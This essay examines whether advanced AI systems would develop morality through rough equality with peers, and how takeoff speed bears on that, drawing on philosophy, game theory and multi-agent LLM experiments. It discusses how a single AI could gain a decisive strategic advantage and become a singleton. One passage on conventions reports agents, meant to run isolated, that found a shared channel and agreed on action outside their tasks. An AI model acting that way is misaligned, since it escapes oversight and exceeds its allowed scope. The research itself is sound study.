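# Takeoff speed and whether AI systems live among rough equals

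## The argument that living among peers makes a mind moral

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Guesses about its length range from minutes to centuries. Most of the debate has been about control, since a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and fix problems, which a fast one may not. But the length of takeoff also matters for the values AI systems end up with. Some people expect advanced AI to become moral largely by itself, because they think social minds develop morality when none of them can dominate the others. A mind in that position has to keep its bargains and care how others see it. If that is where morality comes from, AI systems will need peers of similar strength to develop it, and whether they have such peers depends partly on how quickly the strongest systems pull ahead of the rest.

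The argument runs in three steps.

1. Humans and other social animals evolved among others whom they could not dominate. Cooperation paid under those conditions, and they evolved feelings, and later moral rules, that keep cooperation going.
2. AI systems will be in the same position, with many others of comparable strength around them and good reasons to deal with one another.
3. So AI systems will arrive at similar values.

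### Millidge's version

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out a detailed version of the argument in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 and published the transcript in January 2026. He was answering a pessimistic view of competition that the essayist Scott Alexander popularized. On this view, AI systems can copy themselves quickly, and if they compete for scarce resources, a system that spends effort on anything besides growth loses to one that doesn't, until every value other than growth disappears. Millidge replies that humans and their values came out of exactly this kind of competition. Even plankton, which live under severe scarcity in a nearly uniform ocean, have remained diverse.

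Millidge argues, roughly, that competition produces values by favoring cooperators, because a group that works together beats individuals who fight alone. Cooperators can be exploited, so selection also favors whatever catches and punishes cheats. Affection keeps people helping each other over time, and anger makes them willing to punish someone who broke a deal, even when doing so hurts them. He even defends envy, as a check on anyone who is becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Through culture, people then put these drives into words such as duty and justice and teach them to those born without the concepts. He treats liberalism as a late product of the same process, a set of rules that lets people work together despite many disagreements.

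None of this happens everywhere, and Millidge lists six conditions for it.

- Agents have roughly equal power. Several of them can then join against one that breaks the rules, whereas a dictator who can ignore everybody else has no such reason for restraint.
- Their dealings are positive-sum, meaning that both sides can come out ahead, as in trade. Two agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to bargain over. Millidge worries about AI systems with one fixed aim each, because people want many different things at different times and so find more to exchange.
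- They can police deception and defection (taking the benefits of cooperation without doing one's part). Much of morality, on his account, exists for this purpose. If AI systems could read each other's internal states so well that cheating became impossible, they would cooperate a great deal and have little use for that part of morality.
- They remember past dealings, and reputations get around. The standard model here is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. In a single round, defection wins. Over many rounds with the same partner, a player can answer defection with defection and go back to cooperating when the partner does. Millidge calls a forgiving version of this strategy optimal, which is too strong, since what does best depends on what the other players are doing.
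- They can communicate well enough for diplomacy. AI systems might do much better than humans on this count, since one model could pass its internal states directly to another.
- They have limited computing power. An agent that cannot work out the consequences of every possible theft does better with a flat rule against stealing. An agent that could work them all out would have no need of the rule.

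The list mixes conditions for cooperation with conditions for values. Equal power, gains from trade, memory and communication all make cooperation worthwhile, whereas the limit on computing power explains why agents would settle into a fixed rule instead of deciding each case afresh. A society of AI systems could meet every condition except this limit. It would have trade and probably something recognizable as civilization, but each member would keep recalculating when, if ever, to betray the others. Millidge accepts that this could happen, and adds that the answer might always be "never".

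Limited computing power may not be enough to produce values either. People rely on thousands of rules of thumb and drop them without regret when they stop working. A commuter who has taken the same road for ten years, for example, takes another on the day it closes. But affection for a friend usually lasts even after the friend stops being useful. If AI systems cooperate only as a rule of thumb, they will stop when the balance of power no longer makes it worthwhile. This looks like the weakest point in the move to step 3. Evolution gave humans attachments that outlast their usefulness, but it could probably have stabilized cooperation with quite different drives. It is also unclear whether training an AI system among peers would produce such attachments.

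Millidge offers a second reason for optimism, separate from the argument from peers. Large language models learn from human text, which is full of moral concepts, so they already have a good grasp of what people mean by kindness or fairness. This may well help, but it would help at any takeoff speed, with or without peers, and a system can understand a value without being motivated by it. The argument from peers is about what would give AI systems a continuing reason to act on such values, or to develop them if they started without any.

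### Why step 2 is a forecast

Step 1 is a claim about the past, and on its own it implies nothing about AI. Step 2 links it to AI with a prediction about how many powerful AI systems there will be and how they will compare in strength. Takeoff speed could make that prediction false.

Millidge knows this and gives a reason for his prediction. He thinks one system could improve itself until it left all others behind only if each gain in intelligence brought a further gain at least as large, and most returns in the real world diminish. He therefore expects many competing systems, and the rest of his case depends on this view of takeoff. If he is wrong and a single system ends up with all the power, then by his own account nothing checks it, and everything depends on alignment, meaning whether its makers succeeded in giving it the aims they intended. What he says about human evolution could still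 be true, but it wouldn't apply to such a system.

### Takeoff and its speeds

People use "fast" and "slow" inconsistently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts' summary of his scale, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow" takeoff that would mostly count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world.

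Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (and likewise over eight years before it doubles over two). A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy has recently grown at around 3 percent, which doubles output in a little over two decades, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in living memory. The test distinguishes acceleration from a sudden jump. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one, so a period of very rapid growth precedes explosive growth. If one project makes a sudden breakthrough, the intermediate doublings don't happen.

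For the argument about peers, it is useful to distinguish takeoffs by whether others have time to respond. A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months, which is too short for rivals or institutions to adjust. A *slow takeoff* is continuous and lasts years, and slightly weaker systems are widespread before the strongest appear.

Output is a doubtful measure of that, though, because AI can gain ability at one speed and change the economy at another. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose AI accounts for 1 unit of world output out of 100, and that unit quadruples every year while the other 99 stay constant. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the last year, after growing by only about 64 percent over the previous four. This world fails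 Christiano's test even though AI's growth rate never changed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats how fast AI capabilities improve and how fast AI spreads through the economy as separate disputes. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked and revised it. Gradual improvement with quick adoption could transform the economy without any dramatic jump in ability. The opposite case matters more here. AI could improve very rapidly inside a laboratory while the outside economy barely changed, and outsiders would then see little of the improvement until the developer decided to deploy it.

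Tom Davidson measures ability more directly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he looks at the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that closing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. How long that takes depends on how quickly effective compute grows, which depends partly on how much of the research AI is already doing.

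Both speeds affect whether AI systems have peers. Capability speed largely determines whether another system could resist the leader, while economic diffusion affects whether the systems deal with each other at all. A system that improves for six months inside one company, without trading or negotiating with outsiders, builds no reputation among them and has no partners to lose, even if a rival laboratory is only slightly behind.

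### What a large lead can produce

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let an agent take control of the world against all opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has one depends on its situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. What matters is therefore the agent's lead over everyone else, not just its absolute ability. An AI system that could have taken over the world of 2018 might have no chance in a world already full of slightly weaker systems.

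Takeoff speed affects how much advantage a head start in AI gives. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra compares views of takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one year once AI has automated scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only as machines take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so the change takes years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff at all. Cotra thinks that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons, the country with that lead could probably impose its will on everyone else. On the skeptics' view, the same six months would give it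 very little advantage.

An agent that used such an advantage could become a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This definition covers a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. It also covers a self-enforcing moral code, if enough agents treat its followers better that holdouts find it in their interest to join. Such a code would be close to what Millidge hopes for, since it would have grown out of dealings among many agents. The argument from peers is threatened by a narrower case, in which a single agent or body holds the highest power and no rival can check it. From here on, "singleton" refers to that case.

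The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting state in which several powerful agents exist and none controls the rest. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton in his broad sense, and Millidge grants that a world of many AI systems may drift toward one. A slow takeoff could therefore begin with many comparable systems and still not lead to a multipolar outcome, because a single agent could later take control.

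### Three cases and three questions

In a fast takeoff, one system may gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can respond. In a slow takeoff with many developers, systems of similar strength may coexist for years. In intermediate cases, several systems start out roughly equal, but one later pulls far ahead. In each case, the argument from peers depends on whether a system has peers, whether they remain its peers for long enough, and whether humans are among them.

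A system has peers when it lives in *rough equality* with other agents, meaning that no agent can safely ignore how the others would respond, alone or together. The strongest agent can be much stronger than any single rival and still have peers, as long as it is weaker than all of them combined. Philosophers since David Hume have linked justice to a condition like this.

Duration matters because *cooperative norms* take time to form. A cooperative norm is a shared rule of conduct that puts its followers at some disadvantage at the time and that others uphold through their responses. The *window of rough equality*, the period during which a given set of agents are peers, has to last long enough for such norms to form. If the window later closes, what the agents learned in it has to survive the loss of the conditions under which they learned it. The earlier distinction between the commuter's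 habit and the friend's affection applies here.

Whether AI systems would treat humans morally is a separate question, because they could satisfy all six of Millidge's conditions among themselves and leave people out. They could trade, keep promises and punish cheats with one another while humans had nothing to offer them. The closest precedent is how humans treat other animals. People developed elaborate moral codes for dealing with one another, but for most of history they extended little of that protection to creatures that could not retaliate. Some people now do extend it, even though they give something up to do so. Values can therefore come to protect those who had no part in the bargains that produced them, though this has happened late and unevenly.

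## Why rough equality supports cooperation

The idea that people of similar strength have reason to restrain themselves goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, although he drew a gloomier conclusion from it than Millidge does. In *Leviathan* (1651), he observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This equality gives everyone the same hope of getting what they want. When two people want something only one of them can have, they become enemies, and because neither is safe from the other, each has reason to attack first. Hobbes therefore thought that equality on its own leads to war. He thought people could escape it if each gave up the right to do whatever he liked, on condition that the others did the same. But nobody has a reason to disarm alone, and promises are easy to break, so he wanted a common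 power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which comes close to what this report calls a singleton.

A century later, David Hume considered the opposite case, in which equality is missing. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make humans feel their resentment, however badly they were provoked. Hume thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that the creatures would have no rights or property, because people could take whatever they wanted and suffer nothing for it. He wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality", so he didn't count this relationship of command and obedience as a society.

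Hume regarded justice as a set of rules that people keep because the rules are useful, and he described conditions under which they stop being useful. If goods were unlimited, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will save them and nobody blames them. Hume also included great inequality, as between humans and much weaker creatures. This case is different because the rules would still be extremely useful to the weaker creatures, and useless only to the humans, who hold all the power. Hume's argument therefore explains what the strong have reason to accept better than it explains what is just.

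The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, listed "approximate equality" among five plain facts that explain why every workable society has rules about violence, property and promises. Nobody can dominate the others for long without help, because even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart imagined how things might have been otherwise, with a few people immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep. Such people could gain a great deal from aggression and very little from compromise. (The description would fit some possible AI systems rather well.)

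Hart also saw that rough equality makes enforcement possible, because people who keep the rules can normally overpower those who break them. If the rule-breakers were stronger, punishing them would be about as dangerous as leaving them alone, and the weak would have to submit to a strong man in return for protection. Several strong men might then keep an uneasy peace among themselves. Hart's real-world example was international relations. For centuries, states differed so much in strength that organized sanctions were impossible, and international law covered only matters that no state considered vital.

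Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, drew on Hume and Hart to describe the circumstances of justice, the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. In these conditions, people's powers are close enough that no one can dominate the rest, and others acting together can block anyone's plans. Resources are moderately scarce. Everyone gains from working together, but people have different aims and so disagree about who should get what. Rawls used these conditions to identify when questions of justice arise, and he compared them to physical danger, without which nobody would have occasion to be brave. But rough equality may not make people just, in the same way that danger doesn't make them brave. The argument from peers depends on a causal claim, that agents in these circumstances will tend to cooperate, and supporting that claim requires a mechanism.

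### When the threat of withdrawal is enough

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let R be the reward each player gets in a round when both cooperate, T (the temptation) the payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates, and P (the punishment) the payoff each player gets per round once cooperation has ended. T is larger than R, and R is normally larger than P. Suppose each player answers a single defection by never cooperating again. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one, which could reflect the chance that there will be a next round, or impatience.

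A player that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A player that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Inequality can raise this threshold, as a made-up example with T = 5 and R = 3 shows. An ordinary player who loses its partner drops to P = 1, so its threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If w is the chance of another round, a relationship averaging only two rounds would be enough. A stronger player that does nearly as well alone might drop only to 2.8. Its threshold is 2/2.2, or about 0.91, which means an average of eleven rounds. If it gets 3 without its partner, it loses nothing when the partner withdraws. The threshold is then 1, so the player gains from defecting at any w below 1, however long the game is likely to last.

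In this example, a strong player is one that doesn't need its partner. A player might also be strong because it can seize more when it defects, which raises T. With T = 8 and P = 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

Hobbes's point about joining forces also applies here. Suppose the cheated partner can push the strong player down only to 2.8, but the strong player's other partners hear what happened and withdraw as well, which takes it down to 1. The threshold then falls back to 0.5, so rough equality has to include what others can do together. For this to work, the others must find out about the defection and be willing to give up their own profitable dealings with a player that has not cheated them.

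Permanent withdrawal is a crude rule, since one accidental defection ends cooperation forever. But this game contains no harsher punishment, so if permanent withdrawal fails to deter a player, nothing milder will. Meeting the threshold is therefore necessary for cooperation, but it isn't sufficient. If each player expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating, even in a very long game between exact equals. The calculation gives a partial answer to Hobbes, since it shows that equals who meet repeatedly can keep the peace without a common power over them, though they may fail to. However, it treats the payoffs as fixed, whereas a player that expects to grow stronger has less to fear from future punishment.

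### Unequal players in the laboratory

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, extended this reasoning to groups and tested it on people. In their game, each player receives some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by a number representing the player's productivity, then divide the pot equally. Everyone does best if everyone contributes, but each player would do better in any one round by keeping the money. The researchers proved that full cooperation can be stable only if the threat of permanent withdrawal is enough to sustain it. Their condition has the same form as the threshold above. Each player must expect to gain at least as much from the others' future contributions as they would save by not contributing now.

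They ran the game online with pairs of players in five versions. The last column below applies their condition to the amounts they used.

| Version | Money per round | Productivity | Pairs | Lowest weight on the next round at which full cooperation can be stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 0.25 |
| Unequal money | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 | 0.37 |
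| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 39 | 0.23 |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 40 | none below 1 |

The richer player's position explains most of this pattern. When both players are equally productive, a richer player who contributes all 75 units gets 60 back from the pot, a net loss of 15. The poorer partner's contribution brings the richer player only 20, so the richer player loses little if the partner withdraws. If the richer player is also the less productive one, it loses 26.25 by contributing and gains only 23.75 from the partner's whole contribution. It is then better off without cooperation, however much it cares about the future. But if the richer player is very productive, it loses only 3.75 by contributing, and cooperation is slightly easier to sustain than between equals.

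Participants behaved roughly as the researchers' simulations had predicted. Pairs contributed much more when the richer player was the more productive one than when the poorer player was, and in the latter case cooperation broke down quickly. Pairs with a rich and productive member also generated the largest surplus of the five groups. This is partly arithmetic, because with full contributions those pairs would have gained 75 percent on their money and fully equal pairs 60 percent. The way players matched each other's contributions is more informative. When the richer player was more productive, most pairs settled on giving equal proportions, so that a player with 75 units gave everything if the player with 25 did. When the richer player was less productive, they often matched only the absolute amount their partner gave, and no clear norm emerged.

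Cooperation doesn't require exact equality, and some inequality can even help. Cooperation depends on whether the stronger party would lose more if it ended than it gives up by cooperating. When both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation stops being possible once one player has 80 percent of the money. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer player's is 1.3, this threshold rises to about 93 percent. In simulations by Hauser and colleagues, cooperation also could not evolve when one player received nearly everything. Their experiment tested only modest inequality, in which the richer player had three times as much as the poorer one and could not attack it or take its money. The experiment therefore supports the threshold reasoning for unequal partners but is less relevant to domination.

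### Choosing partners

Someone who has been cheated may be able to leave for a better partner without losing anything, whereas punishing the cheat usually involves some sacrifice. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued that human fairness evolved mainly through people choosing their partners in this way. People who took too large a share lost partners to those who offered more, and people who gave away too much also lost out. On this account, the share someone can insist on depends on their outside option, which is what they could get by dealing with somebody else.

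Suppose two agents can produce 10 units together, and that they split evenly whatever remains after each has received the value of its outside option. If each could get 4 elsewhere, they get 5 each. If one could get 8 elsewhere and the other nothing, the split is 9 to 1. If one could get the full 10 without the other, nothing remains to bargain over. In a large population of similar agents, everybody can replace a greedy partner with someone much the same, so outside options are about equal and so are shares. (These numbers too are only an illustration.)

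Partner choice can protect people who would lose a fight. In a later model, *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (2015), Stéphane Debove, Baumard and André studied a population in which strong individuals could have imposed bad terms on weak ones. Once individuals could choose their partners, strength brought no long-term advantage, and the strong shared equally with the weak. But the weak had to be worth cooperating with and able to leave. A slave may be very useful to an owner and still get nothing, because the owner can stop the slave from leaving.

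Agents can therefore be equal in force but not in usefulness, or the reverse. An agent might be impossible to defeat and still depend on others for goods or information, or it might be easy to defeat and need nobody. Both kinds of equality matter for *social embedding*, which means having lasting dealings with peers whose cooperation is worth having and whose retaliation is worth avoiding. An agent that no longer fears retaliation may still restrain itself because it needs others' cooperation.

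Partner choice also helps close a gap in Millidge's argument between cooperating as a rule of thumb and caring about the other party. People choose friends, spouses and business partners partly by judging their character, and those who cooperate only when it benefits them will often reveal this over the years. Baumard and his coauthors argued that the most efficient way to get a reputation for being moral may be to actually be moral. If so, selection could have favored real attachment to fairness over constant calculation. This depends on good character being hard to fake, because an agent that could imitate it perfectly would gain the same partners without having it.

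### How foragers restrain the strong

The best-known evidence that rough equality shaped human morality comes from hunter-gatherers. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* assumes that their remote ancestors instead lived much as chimpanzees, gorillas and savanna baboons do today, with an alpha male who had won his position by beating the other males one at a time. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans got rid of such males by ganging up on them. In his account, as reviewed in *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, coalitions of lower-ranking men began to intimidate, expel or even kill men who tried to monopolize mates. Boehm thought that these communally approved killings started in the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages, once people had better weapons and could plan together. Among more recent nomadic foragers, the most likely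 target of such a killing has been a man with a history of selfish aggression.

Apes also form coalitions, but *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* notes that these mostly maintain or change the ranking, and the few that bring down a dominant animal tend to be small and short-lived. Most known hunter-gatherers, by contrast, have weak leaders who help the group reach a consensus. The paper's 2008 model supports the idea that better social intelligence explains this difference, because people who can keep track of others' conflicts, remember past events and recruit allies can build a coalition that includes nearly the whole group.

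If this is right, people partly created their own equality. Foragers differ in strength and skill, and a strong man could bully his neighbors one by one. Foragers become rough equals by acting together, so equality depends on cooperation as well as supporting it. Similarly, AI systems that are nearly as capable as the strongest one may still not be its peers if they can't coordinate against it.

Coalitions of this kind are hard to scale up. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) treats gossip as the way people learn whom to trust, and gossip takes time away from finding food and sleeping. In the model, a single coalition becomes impractical beyond about 150 people. The population then splits into rival coalitions, which may fight, move apart or put chiefs in charge. The limit isn't universal, since some larger societies kept an egalitarian outlook, including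 the Iroquois Confederation and the tribes of eighteenth-century Montenegro.

It is less certain how much this record shows about the origins of morality. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) notes that the main evidence comes from present-day foragers, such as the Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza, who are more egalitarian than farming societies. Coalitions against bullies may not be the only reason they are more equal. Where food is patchy and unpredictable, strong sharing norms help everyone get through bad weeks, and those norms could produce equality instead of resulting from it. Some foragers were also not egalitarian. Archaeologists have found signs of slavery among foragers on the Pacific Northwest coast.

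The primatologist Richard Wrangham extends Boehm's idea with his "execution hypothesis", which *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* discusses. He proposes that coalitions executed so many aggressive men that humans became genetically less prone to aggression. If he is right, rough equality led directly to lasting changes in temperament, which the argument from peers requires. But Wrangham says that nobody can work out how often such executions happened or how strongly they selected against aggression. Boehm's mechanism is plausible for many forager bands, but its role in making humans moral remains a reconstruction.

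Equality within a coalition doesn't necessarily help anyone outside it. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* argues that men who could deter one another secured roughly equal food and shelter for all of their families, while the position of women ranged from near equality to extreme subordination. It attributes this partly to pregnancy, which repeatedly left women with less room for political action. Hume thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women down in every country, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance and gain a share in the rights of society.

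### Protection for those who cannot retaliate

One objection is that people also care for those who have no power over them, such as infants, the severely disabled and the dying, and most would be appalled at the suggestion that they do so for fear of retaliation. Hume's theory allows for this, since he distinguished justice from humanity and thought people would owe humanity to his powerless species. But compassion would then be the only check on people's conduct, and Hume knew that it could fail. He wrote that Europeans who considered themselves far superior to American Indians had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them.

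Hart makes the same point about slave-owning societies. The owners may be highly sensitive to one another's claims while regarding the killing of a slave as a waste of resources or a wrong done to the master. Owners kept control because they were organized and armed and the slaves were unable to organize, even though the slaves were individually no weaker and could outnumber them. So compassion can motivate moral conduct without equality, but it has been much less dependable where a whole group lacked the means to resist.

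Hume also thought justice spreads because people find it useful. Families adopt rules for themselves, then join into societies, and societies that trade with each other extend the rules further. This account fits the growth of commercial law quite well but poorly explains the protection of animals, so some of the widening of moral concern must have another cause.

In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf offers a different reply, that mutual advantage itself can protect the vulnerable. Critics of theories like Hume's say that if justice is a bargain for mutual benefit, people who can't contribute have no claim to anything. Vanderschraaf answers that this follows only if the bargain limits its benefits to contributors, which it need not do. In his example, members of a society deal with each other repeatedly, and the able members help those who can never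 help them back because any able member who refuses loses the help of the other able members.

A simple calculation shows the force and the limits of this reply. Suppose that in each round every able member receives help worth 3 from another able member and gives up 1 to help another, for a net gain of 2. Under a more generous convention, each also gives up 1 to help a vulnerable person, which reduces the gain to 1. Anyone who breaks the convention gets no help from then on. By the threshold formula, the generous convention can be stable if members give the next round at least 2/3 as much weight as the current one (T = 3, R = 1, P = 0). So self-interested people can sustain protection of the vulnerable. But a convention that excludes the vulnerable needs a weight of only 1/3, because R is then 2, and it leaves every able member better off.

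Vanderschraaf's argument therefore shows that a society built on mutual advantage *can* include the powerless, but it doesn't give that society a reason to choose the inclusive rule. Humans may choose it out of compassion, or because they know that able people can become disabled and may grow old. AI systems would have no comparable prospect of becoming human, and Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, doubts that anything like Hume's and Rawls's circumstances of justice could easily hold between humans and AI systems. The protection also still depends on rough equality among the able members, because their response is what deters any one of them from refusing to help the vulnerable. A member that no longer needed the others could refuse and lose nothing.

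Perhaps the better hope lies in internalized norms, which people follow without first working out whether they will benefit. Hart observed that some people keep rules because they calculate that the sacrifice is worth it, some because they care about others for their own sake, and some because they think the rules deserve respect in themselves. Only the first group has a reason to stop when the other party becomes powerless. Someone who promised to look after a friend's dog may well keep the promise after the friend has died and can no longer reward or punish anyone. On Baumard's and Wrangham's accounts, humans acquired the other motives through long exposure to partners and coalitions, so norms could outlast the equality that produced them.

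People can follow internalized norms strictly and still apply them only within their own group. The colonists Hume described mostly came from societies with elaborate rules about property and promises, and many kept following those rules among themselves while they took other people's land. Norms that developed among equals may survive a large shift in power without protecting people they never covered.

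The other reason is that someone with power over one victim nearly always has peers elsewhere. The woman who keeps her promise about the dog has neighbors who would think less of her if she didn't. Even absolute rulers have depended on guards, officials and generals who could turn against them, and were vulnerable while they slept. There are therefore many historical cases of people who stayed decent toward someone who could no longer retaliate, but hardly any of a person who could safely ignore everyone at once, as a dominant AI system might.

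## How long cooperative norms take to form among AI agents

Equals who have never dealt with each other have no norms yet. They have to interact repeatedly before they know what the others will do and what happens to cheats, so the time a norm takes depends on how often they interact:

calendar time = rounds needed ÷ rounds per day.

Suppose a norm takes 1,000 rounds of interaction to form. Two villages that trade once a week would need about 19 years, while AI agents that interact once a minute would need about 17 hours. In six months, those agents would complete about 260,000 rounds, as many as the villages would in 5,000 years. So even a takeoff lasting months could leave AI systems plenty of time to develop norms.

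But a round isn't over until each side has found out whether the other kept its word. Two agents might agree within a second to share a shipment of chips that arrives in three months. Such promises allow only four rounds a year, however fast the agents think, and two in a window of rough equality that lasts six months. By the previous section's threshold, that may be too few for the loss of future dealings to deter either agent from breaking its word. Fast agents should settle norms about messages and shared files quickly, and norms about factories, territory or weapons much more slowly. Unfortunately, factories and weapons matter more to whether one system can come to dominate the rest.

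### What fast thinking does not speed up

Checking a promise can take much longer than making it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI systems that want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can commit itself to a procedure, such as accepting no less than half, and try to prove to the other that the commitment is real. Bargaining starts only when each knows what the other has committed to. Reaching that point may require tools that don't exist yet, such as ways to inspect a model's internals well enough to verify its promises. An agent might also delay so that it can develop better ways to commit itself, or it might block information about the other's commitments, because the other has less reason to make a threat that won't be heard.

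If such tools arrive, they could also reduce the number of rounds needed, because an agent that can read another's decision procedure doesn't have to watch it for 1,000 rounds first. Cooperation could then begin almost immediately, but it would depend on inspection, and the agents would have learned little about how to treat partners they can't inspect.

Some kinds of learning are also faster than others. An agent can note in its memory that a certain partner cheats and act on it a second later. The developer has to retrain and test the underlying model to change how it behaves in every new dealing, and that can take weeks or months. Institutions take longer still where they involve people. Agents could probably set up a shared record of broken deals in an afternoon, but a court that can seize a cheat's assets needs laws, staff and a government willing to back it.

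### Agreeing on a convention

Experimenters have mostly studied these questions with groups of language-model agents, each a copy of a model with its own instructions and memory. In these groups, conventions have formed fastest. A convention is a shared way of doing something that everyone gains by following as long as the others do, such as driving on the left. A driver who switches to the right on his own will crash, so he needs no further reason to stay on the left. A fishing quota, by contrast, is a costly norm, because a crew that exceeds it brings home more fish. It holds only if others respond to those who break it.

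*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents could agree on a convention without a central authority. The experiment used groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a group.

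Every group settled on a single letter. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the three Llama models, this took about 15 population rounds, a measure that adjusts for group size, and groups of 200 needed about as many. At one population round a minute, that is 15 minutes. Conventions can also form quickly outside such games. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that were supposed to run in isolation but discovered a shared channel. Within hours they developed conventions for communicating, and within days they agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

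Groups often came to favor one of two letters even when individual agents had no initial preference between them, because agents with mixed experiences of success and failure responded to the two letters differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. With Llama-3-70B, these agents could overturn the weaker convention when they made up 2 percent of the group. With Llama-2-70b, they had to make up 67 percent to overturn the stronger one. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker convention without outside pressure.

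How stable a convention is depends on the alternative it competes with. In a model of large groups of DeepSeek agents, Flint and colleagues found that 3 percent of the group could move the rest from one convention to another, but moving them back required over 63 percent. Sometimes a determined minority that couldn't impose a convention directly could still establish it by first moving the group to an intermediate one, but fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total effort.

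These results show that AI agents can coordinate very quickly, but they are weak evidence about morality because an agent gives up nothing by adopting the group's letter. The committed minorities also didn't have to overcome anyone's interest in keeping the old letter, since every letter earned the same reward once everyone used it.

### Keeping a norm that costs something

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test of whether AI agents will give up resources to help each other, using models that are now several versions old. Twelve agents played 12 rounds of a donor game, in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could benefit only through its reputation. Each donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's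 partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After the last round, the six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations, which would take humans about 250 years, and a whole run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about ten dollars.

Groups of Claude agents became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups did not do so reliably, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Even the Claude groups succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two failures. Five runs can't establish a threshold, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that whether equals end up cooperating may depend on what they expect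 from each other at the start.

Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting donors pay to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's wealth. Claude agents did better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and became much poorer. The mere possibility of punishment may have helped the Claude groups, but this is hard to know because their results varied so much between runs.

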